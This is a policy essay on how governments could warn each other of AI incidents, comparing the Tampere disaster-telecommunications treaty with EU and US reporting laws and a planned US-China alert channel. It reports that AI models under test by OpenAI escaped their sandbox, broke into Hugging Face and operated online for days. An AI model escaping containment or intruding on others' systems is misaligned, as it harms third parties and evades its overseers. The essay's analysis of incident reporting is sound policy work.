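Suppose a company in Estmark runs an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, and the agent damages the software of Oruva's mobile network. Phones stop working across the island, so nobody can call an ambulance.

The Convention's definition of a disaster includes those caused by accident or human activity. Running the agent is a human activity, and damage that its operator did not intend is an accident, so Oruva would not have to decide whether a machine can be responsible. It would only have to show that the disruption was serious and the threat widespread. The loss of emergency calls across an island would probably meet that test, but a break-in at one company probably would not.

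Oruva could then request people as well as 20 satellite terminals, as it would after a cyclone. The *Tampere Convention on the Provision of Telecommunication Resources for Disaster Mitigation* counts personnel, information and training as telecommunication resources, so Norland could send engineers to rebuild the network's software, or instructions for doing so. The treaty would not cover engineers who repair hospital records or power-station controls, unless communications depended on their work.

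Borrowed equipment is less dependable in this kind of emergency. A cyclone in Oruva doesn't damage a terminal stored in Norland, but that terminal may run the same faulty software as the network it is meant to replace. Oruva's security ministry would have a better reason than usual to hold the terminal at the airport, and Article 9 would let national law prevail. If another government had used the agent as a weapon, Oruva would also face the unsettled question of whether the Convention covers war.

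The treaty would do little to help Oruva find out what had happened. It would not require Estmark or the company to explain what the agent did, whether it was still running, or whether Norland's network might be affected next.

### Before anyone comes to harm

A party can request help before its phones fail. Article 4 allows requests for disaster mitigation, which the Convention defines to include measures that prevent, predict or monitor a disaster. If Oruva's engineers noticed the agent in their network, the government could ask for backup terminals the same day, but Oruva would have to discover the danger itself.

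The information-sharing clause in Article 3 covers "health hazards" as well as disasters. The Convention defines health hazards broadly, including epidemics, pandemics and any "other event posing a significant threat to human life or health" that could trigger a disaster. An AI system that altered drug doses in hundreds of hospitals would fit this definition. The theft of a model that could help someone make a pathogen might fit too, although one could object that the theft only makes a later threat possible. A newly discovered weakness in encryption fits badly because it mainly threatens money and secrets.

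A court might read the phrase more narrowly, since the examples beside it are all outbreaks of disease. That would make little difference, because Article 3 does not oblige parties to share such information. Under either reading, a government that knew of a dangerous AI failure could keep quiet about it.

The Convention's membership also limits its use for AI incidents. Most of the leading AI developers are in the United States, which has signed the Convention but not ratified it, and China, which has neither signed nor joined. The treaty therefore creates no obligations between the two countries, or between either of them and Oruva.

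### Reporting laws in Europe and the United States

Some newer laws require notification of AI incidents, but they place that duty on companies. The most relevant are those of the European Union and two American states.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the EU's code of practice | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" in the Act. The code sets two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
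| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as some medical devices | 15 days at most, ten for a death, two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The authority of the member state where the incident happened |
| California's frontier AI law | Developers of frontier models | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or for the 24-hour report a suitable authority such as the police |
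| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

Article 55 has applied since August 2025. The code of practice is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the Act. The rules on high-risk systems, including Article 73, are less settled, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

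California's law has applied since January 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. The law also excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running in July 2026, when its models broke into another company's systems. OpenAI therefore did not have to report the break-in under the law. When a developer does have to report an incident, the notice goes to a state office and not to the public.

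The European duties cross borders in a limited way. A developer in San Francisco that offers its model in the EU must report to Brussels, and national authorities that receive a report under Article 73 must pass it to the Commission. All 27 member states can therefore look in one place. But none of these reporting rules obliges the recipient to warn a government outside the EU or the United States. If the AI Office learned of a failure that could spread to Oruva, it could choose whether to tell the Oruvan government.

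### The channel that Washington and Beijing announced

The most developed plan for international alerts covers only the United States and China. Both governments announced a channel for AI incidents after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House used the term "SI incidents", where SI stands for super intelligence, Donald Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither government mentioned the Tampere Convention in its passage on the channel, so there is no sign that either used it as a model.

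The idea came partly from economic officials. They had talked in New York before the summit about early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

In a speech on 10 November, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent described a channel for rapid warnings about serious incidents, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Bessent said that either side should be able to send a warning about its own models. That sounds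 like permission, much as a party to the Convention "may" request help. If it is only permission, a government could stay silent about an incident without breaking a commitment.

Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments planned another round of talks by November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. This agreement sets a rule for conduct but gives neither side a way to report an accident. As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have said publicly that the channel is working.

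Plans with more members require less of them. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents. Using it would make reports from different countries comparable, but no government is required to do so. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments, but made neither responsible for receiving alerts.

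According to The Decoder, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. The proposal gives foreign governments no role, but it would still help an international channel by producing reports that governments could pass on.

### Who told whom in July 2026

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The two companies took about ten days to work out that they were dealing with the same event.

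The attack began on the weekend of 11 July, and Hugging Face stopped it without knowing who was responsible. On 16 July the company publicly disclosed the intrusion and said it had reported it to law enforcement. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the same day to ask about the breach's effects, evidently unaware of its own part in it. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes what followed. On 19 July OpenAI began to investigate a problem in its own systems and to cancel stolen credentials. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help cancel some of them, and Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them. OpenAI then realised that both companies had been dealing with the same incident.

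OpenAI announced its models' role in the breach on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Tom's Hardware, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the models had apparently operated online for days before anyone intervened.

It is less clear what the US government knew, and when. On 23 July The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had told the federal authorities, and the FBI declined to comment. KQED reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other government bodies, but that account does not give dates or name the bodies. There is no known report of any government formally warning another.

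Outsiders had to wait longer for an account of why it happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, 36 days after OpenAI's announcement. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research had worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact the report, but METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it pointed out a redaction. OpenAI published its own report the same day and conceded in it that it could have reacted sooner, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

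### Who learned of the broken encryption

The second event was a discovery, and nobody has reported harm from it. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. According to the joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, the companies "promptly" told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They have withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how quickly they told the government.

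The American government told at least one ally about the discovery. The chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told journalists on 3 December that the centre had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the officer confirmed the discovery was new and valid but would not name the algorithms. He said questions about who had made it were "for NSA", the US National Security Agency. It is unclear which other governments had advance notice.

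The public first heard of discoveries by AI companies on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US bodies issued a statement about them. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) reported that eight technology companies endorsed the official guidance that day. Soghoian argued that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk, and that its civilian standards institute, not the NSA, should speak for it. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled financial markets.

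Officials had good reason to withhold the details, since attackers would know where to look if the algorithm were named. The companies and the NSA urged users to move to newer encryption standards that the weaknesses do not affect. A bank in Oruva could follow that advice without knowing which algorithm had failed, but it could not tell which of its systems to fix first.

A warning can therefore be useful without revealing the mechanism behind the danger. A future agreement could require governments to report that a danger exists and how to reduce it, while allowing them to withhold how it works. The nuclear notification convention calls for much more detail about an accident, but describing a radioactive release does not help anyone cause another.

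### A desk, a deadline and a list of names

OCHA has had a staffed desk all along, so the Tampere record does not show that a desk is enough. The July break-in suggests what a desk for AI incidents might do. By 19 July one company had reported an attack by an unknown AI agent, and another was investigating trouble in its own systems. The two had already been in contact, but neither realized the incidents were connected until they discussed the credentials. Staff who received reports from both could have compared them and perhaps saved a day.

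That desk would need engineers as well as telephone staff, so it would resemble the IAEA's emergency centre more than the Tampere coordinator, who mostly forwards messages. It would also need OpenAI to report a problem before knowing whether it had harmed anyone outside the company, and most companies would probably prefer to investigate first.

A notification duty with a short deadline, the most obvious addition to the Tampere design, would have done little to speed up disclosure in this case. Deadlines usually run from discovery, so they cannot shorten the time taken to notice an incident, which was most of the delay here. OpenAI connected the two incidents only on 20 July, by which time Hugging Face had already ended the attack. Even a 24-hour deadline starting then would have expired on 21 July, the day OpenAI announced its role. The EU code's five-day limit for a serious cybersecurity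 breach would have given it until 25 July, and California's 15-day limit until 4 August.

An earlier trigger might help more, such as requiring developers to report any escape of a model from its test environment, even if it hurt no one. The drawback would be many reports of small failures. METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and an office that received all of them would need a way to set aside the minor ones.

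The analogy with disaster relief is weakest for incident reporting. A government that asks for satellite terminals after a cyclone discloses only the disaster, whereas one that reports an AI incident may reveal that a company it regulates was careless, or that its intelligence agencies know of a flaw they would like to use. South Africa suffered travel bans for reporting a virus variant that it had only detected, and a government that reports its own company's failure could expect worse. A legal duty to report would not remove these reasons for staying silent.

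Contact lists are cheaper and provoke fewer objections. The Tampere experience suggests keeping a short list of officials rather than an inventory of equipment, which the coordinator never completed. An AI list would need someone at each large developer as well as someone in each government, because ministry officials who receive an alert at night may not know how a model works. The list would have to be current, so the duty to report changes should be stronger than the Convention's.

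Lists would not have solved the problem in July, when the two companies reached each other easily. They would matter more to a country like Oruva. The British agency already knew how to reach the NSA, but Oruva's telecommunications ministry has no such partner and might not know whom to ask about an AI agent in its network.

### What a government can pass on

States cannot share information under a treaty if they do not have it. In July and December, companies had the important facts first, and governments depended on what those companies chose to disclose or were legally required to disclose. Even if the United States had promised to warn China about every escaped model, officials in Washington would still have had to learn of the break-in from Hugging Face, OpenAI or the newspapers. California's law did not require a report, and if it had, the report would have gone to a state office in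 Sacramento.

The need for domestic law therefore looks like the best-supported of these lessons. Article 9 of the Convention shows that a treaty can go unused when officials have no national rule to apply. An AI treaty would need national rules on which companies report, to whom, and which official may send the report abroad. Otherwise, trade secrecy or classification could keep a warning from leaving the country where it began.

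A Tampere party needs its law to let in foreign help, which a government wants during a disaster, but a law on AI reporting has to get information from companies that may want to keep it private. Ministries can improvise a customs waiver in a day or two, but they would find it much harder to improvise a power to demand a company's internal records.

The Convention needs many members before it covers a typical pair of countries. An AI channel between the United States and China would cover a large share of the leading developers with only two members. Requiring 30 ratifications before an agreement takes effect, as the Convention did, therefore makes less sense for AI.

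But developers and victims may be far apart. In the Oruvan example, the company is in Estmark, and the island would get no warning from a line between Washington and Beijing unless one of those governments chose to pass it on. Models that anyone can download weaken the argument further, because a user in any country can run them and may be the first to lose control. A channel that reaches everyone who might need a warning would need nearly every state as a member, not just the few where developers are based.

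### Companies that know first

The Convention lets companies provide help but not request it. This made some sense in 1998, when a government could usually see for itself that a cyclone had destroyed its phone masts. In AI incidents, the same rule would exclude those who know most. Hugging Face detected the attack, OpenAI found the cause, and AI developers found the weaknesses in encryption. If only foreign ministries could use the channel, each of these warnings would arrive second-hand.

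One remedy is to let a company alert the desk directly and send a copy to its own government. Governments may dislike this. The US government evidently wanted a say in the December disclosure, and it would not want Anthropic or OpenAI sending details of broken encryption to an international office with staff from a hundred countries. Direct reports are easier to defend when an incident is already under way, because the attacked company needs help within hours.

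Companies also need a reason to report. A satellite operator that lends terminals after a cyclone earns gratitude, whereas an AI developer that reports an escaped model invites lawsuits and questions from regulators. Article 5 of the Convention, which protects helpers for acts "specifically and directly related" to the assistance, offers one possible answer. Governments could promise not to use a promptly filed report as evidence against the company that filed it, while leaving the company liable for the harm itself. Some aviation authorities give pilots' safety reports similar protection. Protection for AI companies would have to be narrow, because victims of a careless developer have a fair claim to learn what the developer knew.

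Even a company that reports willingly may describe its own conduct too favorably. Outsiders from METR examined an incident at OpenAI within weeks, but they needed OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI could redact what they wrote. An international channel that relied only on companies' accounts would have no way to check them. The IAEA can at least offer to send specialists after a nuclear accident, though the government concerned must agree.

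### Practice before an emergency

Few parties to the Convention can have much experience with its request procedure, since they hold no regular meetings and no formal request is known. This may be one reason they turn to offices they already know. The officials responsible for the nuclear conventions meet, but nobody can tell how much their meetings contributed to the use of those treaties.

*Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) calls for a "habit of talking" between Washington and Beijing. The suggestion seems sound even without strong evidence from Tampere, because a first message about an AI incident would be easy to misread. An American official who reports that a model has escaped might be giving an honest warning or preparing an excuse for a deliberate attack. A Chinese official who has handled several routine messages from the same office would be better able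 to tell which.

The two sides could run exercises without revealing much. Each could invent an incident, send the alert, and time how long the other takes to find someone who can act on it. The Tampere coordinator could have run the same test with a few telephone calls, asking each party to confirm which ministry can accept foreign terminals. Exercises can teach only so much, because the officials taking part have no reputation or secret at stake, but they would still identify wrong telephone numbers.

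### The case for a treaty

A treaty would most help countries without powerful allies. Britain learned of the weaknesses in encryption through a classified relationship, and some other allies may have too. Oruva has no such relationship and would have had to learn of them from the news. If every party had a right to a warning when an incident threatened its networks, Oruva would no longer depend on a larger state thinking to warn it.

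Written terms could also reduce the penalties a country faces for reporting an AI incident. Parties could promise to keep reports confidential for a fixed time and not to ban a country's AI products merely because it gave a warning. A telephone call between two officials cannot bind other countries to those promises. A treaty can also require parties to pass the reporting laws that alerts depend on, provided that it omits phrases such as "to the extent permitted by its national law".

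Governments adopted the two nuclear conventions five months after Chernobyl, which supporters of an AI treaty can cite when critics say treaties take too long. Negotiating an AI treaty may be hopeless today and easy after a serious accident. If so, it would be worth writing the definitions and reporting forms now, while nobody has to defend a particular company.

Governments might accept such a treaty only after weakening it. States agreed to the Convention because it let each party decide how much to do, and even then most did not join. An AI treaty with a vague trigger, a deadline of "promptly" and a national-security exception could appear to guarantee warnings while leaving every government free to withhold them. It might also be harder to replace than to create, since the Convention's amendment rules show how slowly parties can revise a text.

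### The case for a direct line

A bilateral channel between the United States and China may well exist soon, because the two governments have already announced one. Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A notification treaty might not regulate the technology, but it would be a global rule about AI, and an American president would usually need the Senate's consent to ratify it. A treaty made now would probably begin without the United States, where much of the leading research takes place.

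Two governments can also keep a secret more easily than 50, and can change their procedures by exchanging letters. If the first alert arrives in a format nobody understands, they can change the format the same week. The December warnings are some evidence for informal channels, since the British agency received its information through one. The space charter has also handled more than a thousand activations without a treaty, although its members share images of floods rather than evidence of their own mistakes.

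Direct lines between governments fail when one side refuses to talk for political reasons. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister, and China declined. An AI incident could happen during a period of similar tension, or could cause one. A legal duty to answer would not guarantee that a government did, but it would make a refusal harder to explain to other countries.

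On the present evidence, the bilateral line is the better first step, mainly because the two governments that matter most are willing to discuss it. They have yet to name the offices at each end, say which incidents call for an alert, or decide who else should be told. A short written promise to warn any third country whose networks are in danger would fill the largest gap. It could cover Oruva immediately because it would not need thirty ratifications.
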